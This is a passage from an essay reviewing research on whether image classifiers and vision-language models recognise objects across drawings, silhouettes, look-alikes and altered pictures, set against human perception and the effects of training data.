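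Suppression has its own weaknesses, some of which Burgert's team acknowledge. They found that the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, which a network could still have used, so the 20.5% loss from reduced texture is better read as a lower estimate of how much the network depends on texture. Shuffling creates straight edges between the pieces that were not in the original photograph, and these may confuse a network regardless of the lost shape. The team also chose most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 had classified them with high confidence, so the originals may contain unusually strong versions of the cues that network uses.

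All three groups' results fit the idea that older networks used small features, such as patches of fur or pieces of contour, and made little use of how these fit together. Baker's networks gave the same answers when the overall shape was disrupted, and Burgert's basic ResNet-50 kept 83.2% of its accuracy when images were shuffled in nine pieces. People in Burgert's study also coped well with the nine pieces, but they had surface detail to help them, and Baker's shapes had none.

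Which small features a network uses matters less for cartoons. A cartoonist replaces the fur, simplifies the paws and rounds off the ears, so a network that relied on the exact contour of a tiger's ear could miss the cartoon as easily as one that relied on stripes. Toddlers also seem to depend on small features at first, but they soon learn to use the overall arrangement.

### Larger models and other training objectives

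Newer networks are generally closer to people on both kinds of test. Among 16 networks that Hermann and colleagues trained in the same way, those with higher accuracy on ImageNet tended to have a higher shape bias. Size alone does not produce the change. When local shape was disrupted in Burgert's comparison, EfficientNet (30 million weights) retained 24% of its accuracy, while the ResNet-50 with modern training (25.6 million weights) retained 61.8%.

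CLIP's results were closest to people's in every column of the table. Burgert's team think that learning from captions makes a network rely more on a picture's meaning and less on its surface. CLIP's much larger and more varied training set could also explain the result.

A network's reliance on shape may also depend on whether it learns only to label pictures or also to model the pictures themselves. A generative model learns how probable different pictures are, which usually allows it to create new ones. Priyank Jaini and colleagues used such models as classifiers in 2024 and reported that their reliance on shape and their errors were more human-like than those of ordinary classifiers. But the models also differed from ordinary classifiers in size, design and training data.

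Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, held those other differences constant. They trained 11 networks of the same design on the same data, using the fact that the probability of a picture x and its label y together splits into two parts:

log p(x, y) = log p(y given x) + log p(x)

The first part rewards correct labels and the second rewards a good model of the pictures. A setting called α controls the balance, from 0 (labels only) to 1 (pictures only). Shape bias rose steadily with α, and the best mixed networks came close to 70%, far above a standard ResNet-50 but well below people. The researchers' explanation is that texture can be enough to predict a label, but a network that models whole pictures also has to account for how their parts fit together.

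They report that the most human-like networks on each of six tests were mixtures. The tests also covered judgements such as how glossy a surface looks. On the test with conflicting cues, this conclusion depends on considering accuracy as well as shape bias, because shape bias alone kept rising with α. The network with α = 1 had not learned to assign labels, so the team treat its shape bias as unreliable.

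A simpler method may also produce some of this effect. Chang Ortega and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Max Wolff and others, which found that removing fine detail from an ordinary classifier's input partly reproduces the advantages of generative models. This is consistent with Hermann's finding that training on blurred photographs raises the shape bias.

A higher shape bias doesn't reliably predict that a network will cope with unfamiliar pictures. Burgert and colleagues cite research in which neither a shape bias nor a texture bias consistently did so, and evidence that training on restyled pictures can make networks more robust for reasons unrelated to shape. Even a network with a human-like shape bias therefore needs to be tested directly on whether it recognizes the same things across different renditions.

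### Silhouettes and shared mistakes

*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, August 2026) tested 45 models on 80 of the 160 silhouettes from the 2018 study by Geirhos and colleagues, which had published every answer its ten observers gave. The models included older image networks, image-text models such as CLIP, and 30 vision-language models, among them several versions each of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. Each model had to assign each silhouette to one of the same 16 categories.

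The ten people were right 71.9% of the time on average, and 34 of the 45 models scored higher. But the people saw each silhouette for only a fraction of a second, and would presumably have done better with more time. The scores are also imprecise because there were only 80 pictures, and for more than half of the 34 models the 95% confidence interval includes the human average.

Athreya and Malladi also fitted a simple classifier to each older network's output, using the other 80 silhouettes. The ResNet-50's 73.8% therefore does not contradict the failures in Baker's experiments, where the networks had learned only from photographs. It supports Hermann's finding that such networks contain usable information about shape. The vision-language models were tested without this extra training, but some of them may have trained on the silhouettes, which have been publicly available since 2018.

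The researchers mainly wanted to know whether models fail on the same silhouettes as people. Like Li and colleagues with LAION-C, they measured this by error consistency. Suppose a person looks at ten silhouettes and gets seven right, while models A and B each get eight right. A's two errors are on silhouettes the person also missed, and B's are on silhouettes the person recognised. By chance alone, each model would be expected to agree with the person, with both right or both wrong, on 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of silhouettes. A third model, C, makes no errors.

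| Model | Correct | Agreement with the person | Agreement expected by chance | Error consistency κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 10 | 90% | 62% | (0.90 − 0.62) / 0.38 = 0.74 |
| B | 8 of 10 | 50% | 62% | (0.50 − 0.62) / 0.38 = −0.32 |
| C | 10 of 10 | 70% | 70% | (0.70 − 0.70) / 0.30 = 0 |

A and B are equally accurate, but only A fails on the same pictures as the person. Athreya and Malladi compare each model with all ten people at once, using the share of them who recognised each silhouette. They show that κ is then a rescaled covariance, so it is high when a model tends to fail on the silhouettes that most people find hard.

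Pairs of people had an average κ of 0.489. Only four models reached that level: Claude Opus 4.6 (0.589), GPT-5.4 (0.536), GPT-5.5 (0.510) and GPT-5.4-Pro (0.493). All four were also more accurate than the average person. Another 30 models were too, but their consistency was typically about 78% of the human level. SigLIP, an image-text model similar to CLIP, was more accurate than CLIP (83.8% compared with 75.0%) but had a lower κ (0.365 compared with 0.453). The researchers describe the best results as parity with people because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the human figure.

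Error consistency can vary independently of accuracy only within limits, although Athreya and Malladi treat the two as independent. A model that is right 95% of the time makes too few errors to share many with a person who is right 72% of the time, so its κ with that person cannot exceed 0.24. No model in the study was accurate enough for this limit to explain most of the low κ values. GPT-5.4-Pro, the most accurate at 85.1%, still matched the human level of error consistency, though its figures exclude six silhouettes for which it gave no usable answer. On easier tests, however, the best models would look less human simply because they rarely make errors.

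Models that made human-like errors on silhouettes did not always answer like people in the study's other tests. When asked to pick the odd one out of three colours, Claude Opus 4.6 made the same choice as people 54.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for GPT-5.4-Pro.

### Human-like errors and having a concept

A network used as a model of human vision has to make human-like errors. If it recognises silhouettes that people miss and misses ones they recognise, it probably doesn't work the way human vision does, however accurate it is. Software that stands in for human viewers also has to make human-like errors, for instance when it checks whether a chart is readable, which is the use Athreya and Malladi have in mind.

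The results from the ten people are good evidence that having the concept of a tiger or a bear does not require a particular pattern of errors. Error consistency between two of them ranged from 0.15 to 0.81, but nobody would infer that the pair with the lowest score had different concepts of a bear. They saw each image only briefly, and some of their errors must have come from lapses of attention or from which detail they happened to notice. Model C in the example above recognises every silhouette and has an error consistency of zero, but it would be odd to say that it lacks the concepts because it never makes a person's mistakes. Chang Ortega and colleagues similarly warn that a more human-like model may reproduce human errors and biases.

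Errors can still be evidence of what a system has learned, especially if we look at which wrong answers it gave, but error consistency is calculated only from whether each answer was right. Someone who mistakes a briefly shown bear for a dog has noticed that it is a four-legged animal. VGG-19 labelled a porcupine's silhouette "bald eagle", and AlexNet labelled a lion's silhouette "goose", which suggests that neither network detected the overall shape.

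Athreya and Malladi also recorded how often each model gave the most common human answer, right or wrong, which allows a rough comparison of this kind. GPT-5.4 gave the correct answer 77.5% of the time and the most common human answer 80.0% of the time, so on some silhouettes it made the same mistake as most people. SigLIP was correct more often, at 83.8%, but gave the most common human answer only 75.0% of the time. Some of that difference comes from silhouettes that SigLIP got right and most people got wrong, and those cases are no reason to doubt how well it has learned the categories.

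## Experiments that change the training data

A model that recognises a cartoon tiger may be applying what it learned from photographs, or it may have trained on thousands of cartoon tigers. To separate the two explanations, researchers train a new network on data that excludes one kind of picture, such as cartoons, and then test it on that kind.

### Skill at one distortion does not carry over

An early experiment of this type used distorted photographs instead of drawings. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues began by comparing people with three networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs (*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, 2018). They altered the pictures in twelve ways, such as blurring, rotating or adding random noise. People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed, but people coped better with all the other changes.

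The researchers then trained new networks from scratch, each on photographs with one type of distortion. Each network beat people by a wide margin on the distortion it had trained on, so the design of these networks doesn't prevent them from recognising objects through heavy noise. But the skill rarely carried over to other distortions. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise makes every pixel randomly lighter or darker. The two look much alike to people, yet a network trained on one did little better than guessing on the other.

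Training on more kinds of distortion did not solve the problem. Two more networks, trained on every kind of picture except one type of noise, did well on all eight kinds in their training data but scored only 11 to 14% on the missing one. Guessing would score 6.25%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%. People scored 45.6% on uniform noise, although they had probably never seen photographs altered in exactly this way.

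Noise may be an unusually hard case, because it changes every small patch of a picture, while a drawing keeps many of the object's contours. So a network may not have to train on drawings to recognise them, even though it would if drawings worked like noise.

### Why CLIP does better on renditions

CLIP classified renditions far more accurately than ImageNet classifiers that were equally good on photographs. Because CLIP differed from those classifiers in several ways, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested five possible causes in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022): the number of training images, the kinds of training images, the captions, the sentences that present the candidate labels during a test, and the training objective of matching images with texts.

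To isolate the effect of captions, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network on these captions, as CLIP does, and another on the usual labels for the same photographs. The caption-trained network lost about as much accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of picture as ordinary ImageNet classifiers do, so its effective robustness was close to zero. It correctly classified 31.5% of ImageNet's test photographs, but only 10.9% of the renditions in ImageNet-R and 2.7% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch.

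They also tried the reverse, keeping a varied collection of images but almost eliminating the role of language. Using YFCC-15M, a collection of captioned Flickr images, they trained a network first on the images alone and then on labels made by searching the captions for ImageNet category names. This network used no language model but came close to the results of CLIP training. The number of images was also an unlikely cause, because earlier studies had found that training on a random subset of a collection lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

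Fang and colleagues conclude that the greater diversity of CLIP's training images explains almost all of its robustness. Captions help indirectly, by letting engineers use a huge variety of images without paying anyone to label them. The conclusion doesn't settle what kind of diversity matters. CLIP might have learned a better concept of a tiger from photographs taken in many more settings, or it might simply have trained on many drawings.

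### Removing drawings from the training data

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested whether CLIP does well because it trained on near copies of the test pictures. They used LAION-400M, the public collection of captioned web images, which contains near copies of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch. ImageNet's training set contains near copies of 0.04%. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches that had a near copy in the collection, but 35% of those with no similar picture there.

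The team removed duplicates from LAION, which left about 200 million images, and added the ImageNet training photographs. For each test picture, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and deleted any image in the large collection that was even more similar to the test picture. They measured similarity by comparing image vectors from an existing CLIP model. After the deletions, the large collection was no closer to the test pictures than ImageNet is.

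Retraining CLIP without these images lowered its accuracy only a little. Deleting 8.3 million images reduced its score on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%, and deleting 5.7 million reduced its ImageNet-R score from 72.9% to 69.5%. When the team deleted the closest matches to six test sets at once, 12.4 million images, the scores were 44.1% on ImageNet-Sketch and 67.9% on ImageNet-R. An ImageNet classifier with the same accuracy on photographs would be expected to score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, so CLIP still led by roughly 30 points.

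Near copies are therefore not the main reason for CLIP's high scores. But the deletion rule removed only images that closely resembled a test picture. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, the rule removed similar sketches but left those of cats and chairs, and perhaps those of dogs drawn in a very different style.

A year later, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tried to remove every rendition. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, mainly by surface texture. Images that preserved fine texture counted as natural, those with flat or simplified texture as renditions, and mixed cases as ambiguous. They used 13,000 of these labels to train classifiers to sort the remaining images. The classifiers were set strictly enough that about 98% of the images they accepted were of the right kind. This produced LAION-Natural, with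 about 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million. Almost two-thirds of the collection was too uncertain to include in either.

The same classifiers found at least 11 million renditions in the collection that was supposedly corrected in 2023, which may explain why accuracy fell so little. The team then trained CLIP models on collections of equal size. The table gives the models' average accuracy in percent on several test sets, from which the team had removed pictures of the wrong kind.

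| Training images (about 57 million in each case) | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |

When trained without renditions, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions but none on photographs. The random sample also differs from LAION-Natural in that it includes many ambiguous images, so the comparison between the models trained on them is not conclusive. But adding back only clear renditions restored the lost accuracy, which is strong evidence that their absence caused the loss. The loss was similar with smaller training sets, down to four million images.

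A network learns something from photographs that it can use on drawings, but it learns much more from each drawing. The tests have hundreds of categories, so a score of 17.8% is far better than guessing. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues added renditions step by step, the models that had more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. Their conclusion that training on web data creates only an illusion of generalisation therefore seems too strong.

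### Cartoons in the training data, but none of tigers

A model trained on web images has usually seen many cartoons. The harder cases are things it has never seen as a cartoon. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested such cases directly in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*. They combined captioned ImageNet photographs with DomainNet and chose 15 of DomainNet's 345 categories for testing. These included banana, which Bouchard asked about, and lion, but not tiger.

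Clip art is the closest of DomainNet's media to cartoons. To test it, the researchers trained CLIP models on four different mixtures:

- photographs of everything, with almost no renditions;
- photographs, plus paintings, sketches, doodles and infographics of everything, but no clip art;
- photographs, plus clip art of the 330 other categories;
- photographs, all the other media, and clip art of the 330 other categories.

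For comparison, they trained models on versions of the last two mixtures that included clip art of the 15 test categories. They repeated the procedure for each of the other media. The table shows the percentage of pictures from the 15 test categories that the models classified correctly when choosing among all 345 categories. "Test medium" means the kind of picture named at the head of the column.

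| Training data | Clip art | Paintings | Sketches | Doodles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 20.3 | 34.1 | 19.5 | 0.8 |
| Photographs and the other media | 27.4 | 33.8 | 30.1 | 4.8 |
| Photographs and the test medium, without the 15 categories | 17.1 | 31.4 | 19.2 | 2.0 |
| The same, with the 15 categories | 37.2 | 45.5 | 50.3 | 56.0 |
| Photographs, the other media and the test medium, without the 15 categories | 27.6 | 34.6 | 28.1 | 1.7 |
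| The same, with the 15 categories | 36.6 | 41.8 | 44.3 | 51.5 |

These results suggest that if a model has seen tigers only in photographs, training on cartoons of other things will not help it recognise a cartoon tiger. Training on clip art of the other 330 categories gave 17.1% accuracy, slightly less than the 20.3% without any clip art. Paintings and sketches that included the test categories raised accuracy to 27.4%, and adding clip art of other categories to them made almost no difference. Accuracy reached about 37% only when the training data included clip art of the test categories themselves. In a further test, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number of such pictures, so a few examples were not enough to close the gap.

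The researchers suspected that training on clip art can make a model worse at clip art because the model learns a shortcut. If every sketch in the training data shows one of 330 things, a model can learn that any sketch must show one of those 330, which rules out a lion, since it is not among them. To check this, they replaced the training sketches with sketches of things that were not among the 345 possible answers. Accuracy on sketches of the test categories rose from 19.2% to 27.1%, and from 28.1% to 36.9% when the training data also contained the other media.

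So the models learned something general about sketches, but a bias toward classes that had appeared as sketches in training partly offset this. A model trained on cartoon lions and dogs, but only on photographs of tigers, would probably tend to label a cartoon tiger as a lion or a dog. It would do better if those labels were not available.

These models were small by current standards, trained on roughly half a million to ten million images, and their accuracy was low throughout. With the largest collection, clip art of other categories did help slightly (48.7% compared with 46.1%), but that collection already contained many sketches and clip-art images, possibly including some of the test categories. Kempf and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures. These also benefited from varied media, though they usually scored somewhat lower than CLIP. This broadly supports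 Fang's finding that the images matter more than the captions.

### How often a concept appears

Both the number and the medium of a concept's training images matter. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets and estimated how often each one appears in five public training collections. They counted an image only if its caption contained the concept and an image-tagging program found it in the picture. They then compared the counts with the performance of ten CLIP models and 24 image-generating models.

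For the CLIP models, accuracy on a concept followed a simple pattern:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log10(number of training images of the concept)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the model and the test, and b is the number of percentage points gained when the number of images grows tenfold. If b is 10, going from 1,000 to 10,000 images of tigers would add ten points, but the next ten points would take another 90,000 images. The researchers see this as evidence that such models learn inefficiently. They also object to the term "zero-shot", because a model's success on a concept depends heavily on how many examples of it were in the training data.

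A model might recognise frequent concepts better only because its training data are more likely to include near copies of their test pictures. To test this, the team took the deduplicated LAION collection of 200 million images, removed the 50 million most similar to the test sets, and trained a new model on the rest. This model was much less accurate overall, but frequency still predicted which concepts it recognised well.

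The pattern is a correlation across concepts, and common things may also be easier to recognise. The counts also do not separate photographs from renditions, so a cartoon tiger with a suitable caption could count as an image of a tiger. High accuracy on tigers in general therefore does not imply high accuracy on cartoon tigers.

### What happens inside the networks

A network can fail on a drawing even if it processes much of the drawing the same way as a photograph. Singer, Seeliger and Hebart (2020) studied this in *The representation of object drawings and sketches in deep convolutional neural networks*, using VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. They used three pictures of each of 42 objects: a photograph without its background, a line drawing, and a highly simplified sketch. The 480 people who named the objects online were almost always right, with slightly lower scores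 for the sketches. VGG-16 did well on the photographs but poorly on both kinds of drawing.

For each layer of the network, the researchers then measured how much the responses to every pair of objects differed, first using the photographs and then the drawings. If the network represents objects the same way in both media, two objects that produce similar responses as photographs will also do so as drawings. The two sets of differences were very similar in the middle layers, but the similarity dropped sharply after the fourth of the network's five pooling stages, shortly before the output.

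This suggested that the earlier layers already extract what is needed to recognise a drawing. To test this, Singer and colleagues kept those layers fixed and retrained only the later ones on the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch. The network then did about as well on line drawings as on photographs. The result supports Buckner's view that convolutional networks form real abstractions, and agrees with Hermann's finding that they contain information about shape that their answers do not reflect. But the network was retrained on drawings of the categories, so it had not learned to recognise drawings from photographs alone. It also still did poorly on the simplified sketches, as did a version of VGG-16 trained on restyled photographs to make it rely less on texture.

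Kempf's models had a similar problem with DomainNet's 20-second doodles. They classified 50.7% of doodles correctly when the training data contained doodles of the same category, but only 1.7% when it did not. The researchers first suspected the captions, because some used words such as "doodle", which might have led the network to represent doodles as a separate group. When they retrained with captions that never mentioned the medium, the final image vectors of doodles moved closer to those of other pictures, but accuracy on categories with no doodles in the training data fell to 0.7%.

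They then identified the units (the network's smallest components) that contributed most to each answer, and traced the strongest connections between them. Doodles had fewer of these units and connections in common with other media than those media had with one another. The network seems to have learned to recognise doodles partly through separate units and connections, much like the two-cue learner with separate weights for each medium. However, the difference was modest on one measure of overlap (0.218 for doodles and 0.268 for the other media). The researchers also did not show that increasing the overlap would improve accuracy.

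In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI reported that some individual units in CLIP respond to the same subject in different forms. They called these units multimodal neurons. One responded to photographs of spiders, to the written word "spider", and to Spider-Man, both drawn and in costume. This unit connects photographs with drawings more directly than anything found in VGG-16. But captions on the web use "spider" for all these pictures, so CLIP could have learned the connection from examples of each. The unit is good evidence that CLIP links these forms, but it doesn't show that CLIP could recognise a subject in a medium absent from its training data.

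### How much is coverage and how much is transfer

A rough estimate of transfer is a model's accuracy on renditions after training only on photographs, divided by its accuracy after training on renditions as well. In the LAION experiment, the ratio is 17.8/39.6, or 45%. In Kempf's experiments, it is 75% for paintings, 55% for clip art, 39% for sketches and 1% for doodles. Transfer from photographs is therefore substantial for media that keep much of an object's appearance, but almost absent for media that reduce it to a few strokes.

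Transfer between kinds of rendition is easier. A model trained on every other medium, and on clip art of other things, reached 75% of the accuracy it would have had if it had also seen clip art of the test categories. For sketches the figure is 63%, or 83% when the training sketches showed only things that were not among the possible answers. These percentages come from small CLIP models, and a larger model might transfer more. For CLIP trained on LAION, though, about half of the accuracy on renditions depends on having seen renditions in training.

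Even the 45% may be too high, because no filter guarantees that the training data contain only photographs. If 2% of LAION-Natural's images are misfiled, that is more than a million pictures, some of them probably drawings. The labelling rules also allowed photographs of objects with logos and of road signs with a walking figure, so the network could still learn from small drawings inside photographs. The underlying difficulty, already noted in the 2023 study, is that nobody has a definition of a sketch precise enough to settle whether a tattoo counts as one.

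These experiments also require access to the training images and enough computing power to retrain the model. Outside researchers cannot run them on a commercial vision-language model whose training data are secret, so they cannot tell how well it would recognise cartoons if it had never seen one. The comparison with people is also imperfect, because the boy who named line drawings at 19 months is the closest human equivalent of a network trained only on photographs, and he too had seen a few pictures.

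## Look-alikes and disguises, in test sets and in use

Training on more renditions makes a network label a wider range of pictures "tiger". But to classify a tiger costume correctly, it must not use that label, even though the picture resembles a tiger.

### What a list of names leaves out

Suppose engineers are training a supervised classifier whose labels include "tiger" and "toy", and they must give each picture of a plush tiger one of the two. If they choose "tiger", training rewards the network for treating the toy and the animal alike. If they choose "toy", training penalises any probability the network gives to "tiger", although the toy's resemblance to a tiger is its most noticeable feature. Splitting the probability evenly between the two labels does not help, because that is also the right answer for a blurred photograph that could show either, whereas there is no real doubt about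 what a plush tiger in plain view is.

By about the age of five, most children can distinguish what a toy tiger looks like from what it is. A classifier could do the same if engineers gave it separate outputs for appearance and identity, or added labels such as "toy tiger" and "person dressed as a tiger", but they would need training pictures for every combination. Image-text and vision-language models do not have this limitation because users can ask them about either in words.

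### How well CLIP separates real things from look-alikes

Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference*, tested whether CLIP can tell real things from look-alikes. They collected RoLA ("Real or LookAlike"), a set of about 1,200 pictures in 16 categories, including cats, elephants, spiders, cars and houses. Roughly 700 pictures show look-alikes and 500 show real things. The look-alikes are toys, sculptures, drawings and examples of pareidolia, in which a chance pattern resembles something.

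In the first test, CLIP compared each picture with two sentences that already named the right category, such as "A photo of a real cat" and "An image of an object that looks like a cat", so it only had to distinguish real things from look-alikes. With this pair of sentences, the best the researchers found, it was right 81% of the time. Always answering "look-alike" would have been right about 58% of the time, because the collection has more look-alikes than real things. Changing the second sentence to "A photo of a cat pareidolia" lowered accuracy to 59%.

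The researchers then looked for the distinction in CLIP's image vectors, without using sentences. For each category k, they averaged the vectors of the look-alikes, averaged those of the real things, and subtracted one average from the other:

d_k = average look-alike vector in k − average real vector in k

Along the resulting direction, pictures of that category become less like the real thing and more like an imitation. To test cats, for example, they averaged the directions of the other 15 categories, so no picture of a cat contributed. They classified a cat picture as a look-alike if its vector's similarity to this average direction was at least 0.22. Accuracy over all the categories was 87.8%. It rose to about 95% when they blended the direction with the vector of a single sentence, giving the direction about three-quarters of the weight.

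A direction calculated from dogs, cars and spiders also separates real cats from look-alikes, so CLIP must represent part of this difference in the same way across categories. Classifying images with the sentences makes poor use of this information, probably because captions often use the same word for an animal and a toy of it.

However, the improvement from 81% to 95% overstates how much the sentences miss. The researchers calculated the direction from several hundred labelled pictures, whereas CLIP used the sentences without any examples. They also tried several thresholds and blends and reported the best results, which tends to make accuracy look higher than it would be on new pictures.

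The direction may also partly separate photographs from drawings, since the real things appear in photographs and many of the look-alikes are drawings. Cohen and colleagues varied the materials, colours and lighting to reduce such cues, but their accuracy figures combine all four kinds of look-alike. An ordinary photograph of a person in a tiger suit, often with realistic fur, might well fall on the "real" side. RoLA has no costume category, so the study does not test this.

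The team also used the direction to improve image searches. They used CLIP to search Conceptual 12M, a large collection of captioned web images, and paid crowd workers to judge the top five results. When the query was only the name of a category, the workers judged 23.1% of the results to be real examples of it. Putting "a photo of a real" before the name raised this to 66.3%, while shifting the original query's vector away from the look-alikes raised it to 77.7%. Doing both raised it to 83.3%.

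The crowd workers judged only search results and did not take the classification test, so there is no human score to compare with the 81% or the 95%. The CLIP model was also a small version from 2021, so the results are weak evidence of how well a vision-language model from 2026 would separate toys from animals.

### Accepting a misleading name

Newer models that take words as input can also accept a name that fits only part of what a picture shows. In *From Pixels to Concepts*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with segmentation models, which mark the exact pixels an object occupies. A user types a name, and the model should mark the matching object or report that there is none.

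The researchers edited photographs in three ways and asked three people to check the results. In 1,111 of the 2,146 test cases, they gave an object the surface of something else, such as a suitcase with a giraffe's pattern or a vase that looks like a watermelon. In 593 cases they changed the surroundings. In the other 442 they kept the shape but changed the material, turning a living dove into a crystal sculpture or an aeroplane into a cloud. They tested each model with a correct name and a misleading one.

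The models often outlined the object accurately even when the prompt was the misleading name. In one example, the researchers had placed a teddy bear in a snowy scene. SAM3, a recent segmentation model, correctly outlined it when given the prompt "teddy bear", but also did so with high confidence when given "polar bear". A model that accepts any name as input therefore does not necessarily reject the wrong ones. Liang and colleagues point out that the usual tests reward accurate outlines and rarely check whether it does.

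Of these examples, the crystal dove is the most like a toy tiger, because it has an animal's shape but is not an animal. The painted suitcase has only an animal's surface appearance. A good costume imitates both shape and surface, so it is likely to be harder to tell from a real animal than either object, unless the model uses details such as the costume's zip.

### A giraffe without spots and a dog with five legs

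Seeing through a costume means letting one unexpected detail outweigh the overall impression. To test whether models detect such details, researchers have used pictures of animals that lack a typical feature or have an extra one. These animals are the reverse of look-alikes because they belong to their category but look wrong, like the three-legged tiger in Kripke's argument.

In July 2023, a giraffe was born at a zoo in Tennessee with a plain brown coat instead of spots. On her blog AI Weirdness, Janelle Shane showed photographs of it to two vision-language models of the time, MMICL and InstructBLIP. MMICL's output did not mention the missing spots. InstructBLIP described the giraffe as striped when Shane asked whether it was "striped, spotted, or plain", and as spotted when she listed "spotted" first. It once correctly described the coat as an unusual plain brown, but not when she repeated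 the question.

Shane called the experiment "entirely unscientific", but she included a useful control. She asked InstructBLIP the same questions about a giraffe with a normal coat and got the same range of answers, including "striped". The model's answers about the coat therefore seem to have had little to do with the picture, and a tendency to describe every giraffe as spotted would not be enough to explain them.

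Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Vision Language Models are Biased*. They used an image generator to make pictures of 91 well-known animals and then add a leg to each, producing 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They asked five leading models of early 2025 to count the legs, and the models were right 2.1% of the time on average. GPT-4.1 was right 9.5% of the time, and the other four (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, o3 and o4-mini) less than 1% of the time. People can count the legs almost perfectly after looking for two seconds.

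On a smaller set of unaltered pictures, which also included logos, flags and game boards, the models identified every subject and answered every counting question correctly. On the altered animals, 94% of their wrong answers were the animal's usual number of legs. This suggests that the models recognised a dog, for example, and answered with the number of legs dogs normally have. If they had simply miscounted, their wrong answers would have varied more.

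Prompting the models to check their answers raised average accuracy across all the topics in the test only from 17.1% to 19.8%, while removing the background raised it to 38.1%. Providing examples of other animals with abnormal legs raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 16 to 51 percentage points, depending on the set-up. It added at most eight points for o4-mini, whose responses sometimes included doubts about whether the examples were labelled correctly.

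To find out which part of a model causes the miscount, Vo and colleagues examined a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision. A simple classifier fitted to the output of its image network, SigLIP, could tell four-legged from five-legged mammals 95.3% of the time. The complete model was right 49.7% of the time, no better than guessing, and answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals. The information was still present at the end of the language model, where a fitted classifier reached 89.1%. They conclude that the image network detects the extra leg and the language model overrides it with what it has memorised.

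This resembles the RoLA result, in which CLIP's vectors also contained information missing from its answers. But the same small model told four plain rectangles from five only 65.5% of the time, although neither number is more typical of rectangles, so some of its trouble was with counting itself. If the researchers made the five-legged animals by editing pictures of normal ones, as in their main test, the fitted classifier may also have had an advantage, because it could have learned to detect traces of the editing as well as the extra leg.

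### Unexpected features in tests from 2026

Later models still make this kind of error, though less uniformly. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that GPT-5 answered 93.2% of counting questions correctly on original pictures but only 15.1% on altered ones, where 84.5% of its answers gave the number one would usually expect. On a set of altered industrial pictures, however, it was right 85.1% of the time, so the problem depends heavily on the subject.

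The most informative of these tests, *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), compares 16 vision-language models with people. It has 554 pairs of pictures, each made up of a normal picture and an altered one in which an animal or object has the wrong number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. The models chose from four possible numbers. They averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, and they chose the usual number in 77% of their errors on the altered pictures. People scored 98.9% on the normal pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones. Each human answer was the majority choice of 25 people, which hides individual mistakes, but this can explain only a small part of the gap.

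| Models or people | Source | Original pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five models of early 2025, counting legs | Vo and colleagues | 100 (all topics) | 2.1 |
| GPT-5 | *Seeing What Is Actually There* | 93.2 | 15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | *Seeing What Is Actually There* | 84.1 | 19.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, without reasoning | Alzahrani and colleagues | 96.9 | 47.5 |
| Average of 16 models, without reasoning | Alzahrani and colleagues | 91.6 | 49.5 |
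| People | Alzahrani and colleagues | 98.9 | 97.5 |

Each study used its own pictures, so the rising scores in the last column don't measure progress. Many of the changes in CounterCount, such as giving a giraffe five heads, are more obvious than one extra leg. The multiple-choice format explains little of the difference, since the models still averaged 46.8% when they had to supply the number themselves.

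The models wrongly gave the usual number about two-thirds of the time when the researchers had removed a part, as in a three-legged tiger, compared with 22 to 36% when they had added one, as in a five-legged tiger. Replacing the animal's name in the question with the word "animal" made almost no difference, so the models must be getting the usual number by recognising the animal in the picture.

Alzahrani and colleagues also argue that the models have the necessary visual information but underuse it. Adjusting the open models to give more weight to the parts being counted raised accuracy on altered pictures by 3.3 percentage points. That supports their view, but the gain is small compared with the 42-point gap between normal and altered pictures, even with the best of 12 settings chosen for each model. Telling the models that some images had been altered added 4.3 points, and letting four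 of them reason before answering added 3.8.

Training helps mainly with pictures similar to the training pictures. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) describes two small Qwen models that got none of the altered animals from Vo's test right. After training on simple computer-drawn birds and normally four-legged animals, with varying numbers of legs, they got between 22% and 35% right. They improved less, and less consistently, on the other subjects in the test, such as logos and flags. The models had learned to check legs, which would not help them recognize a costume by its zip.

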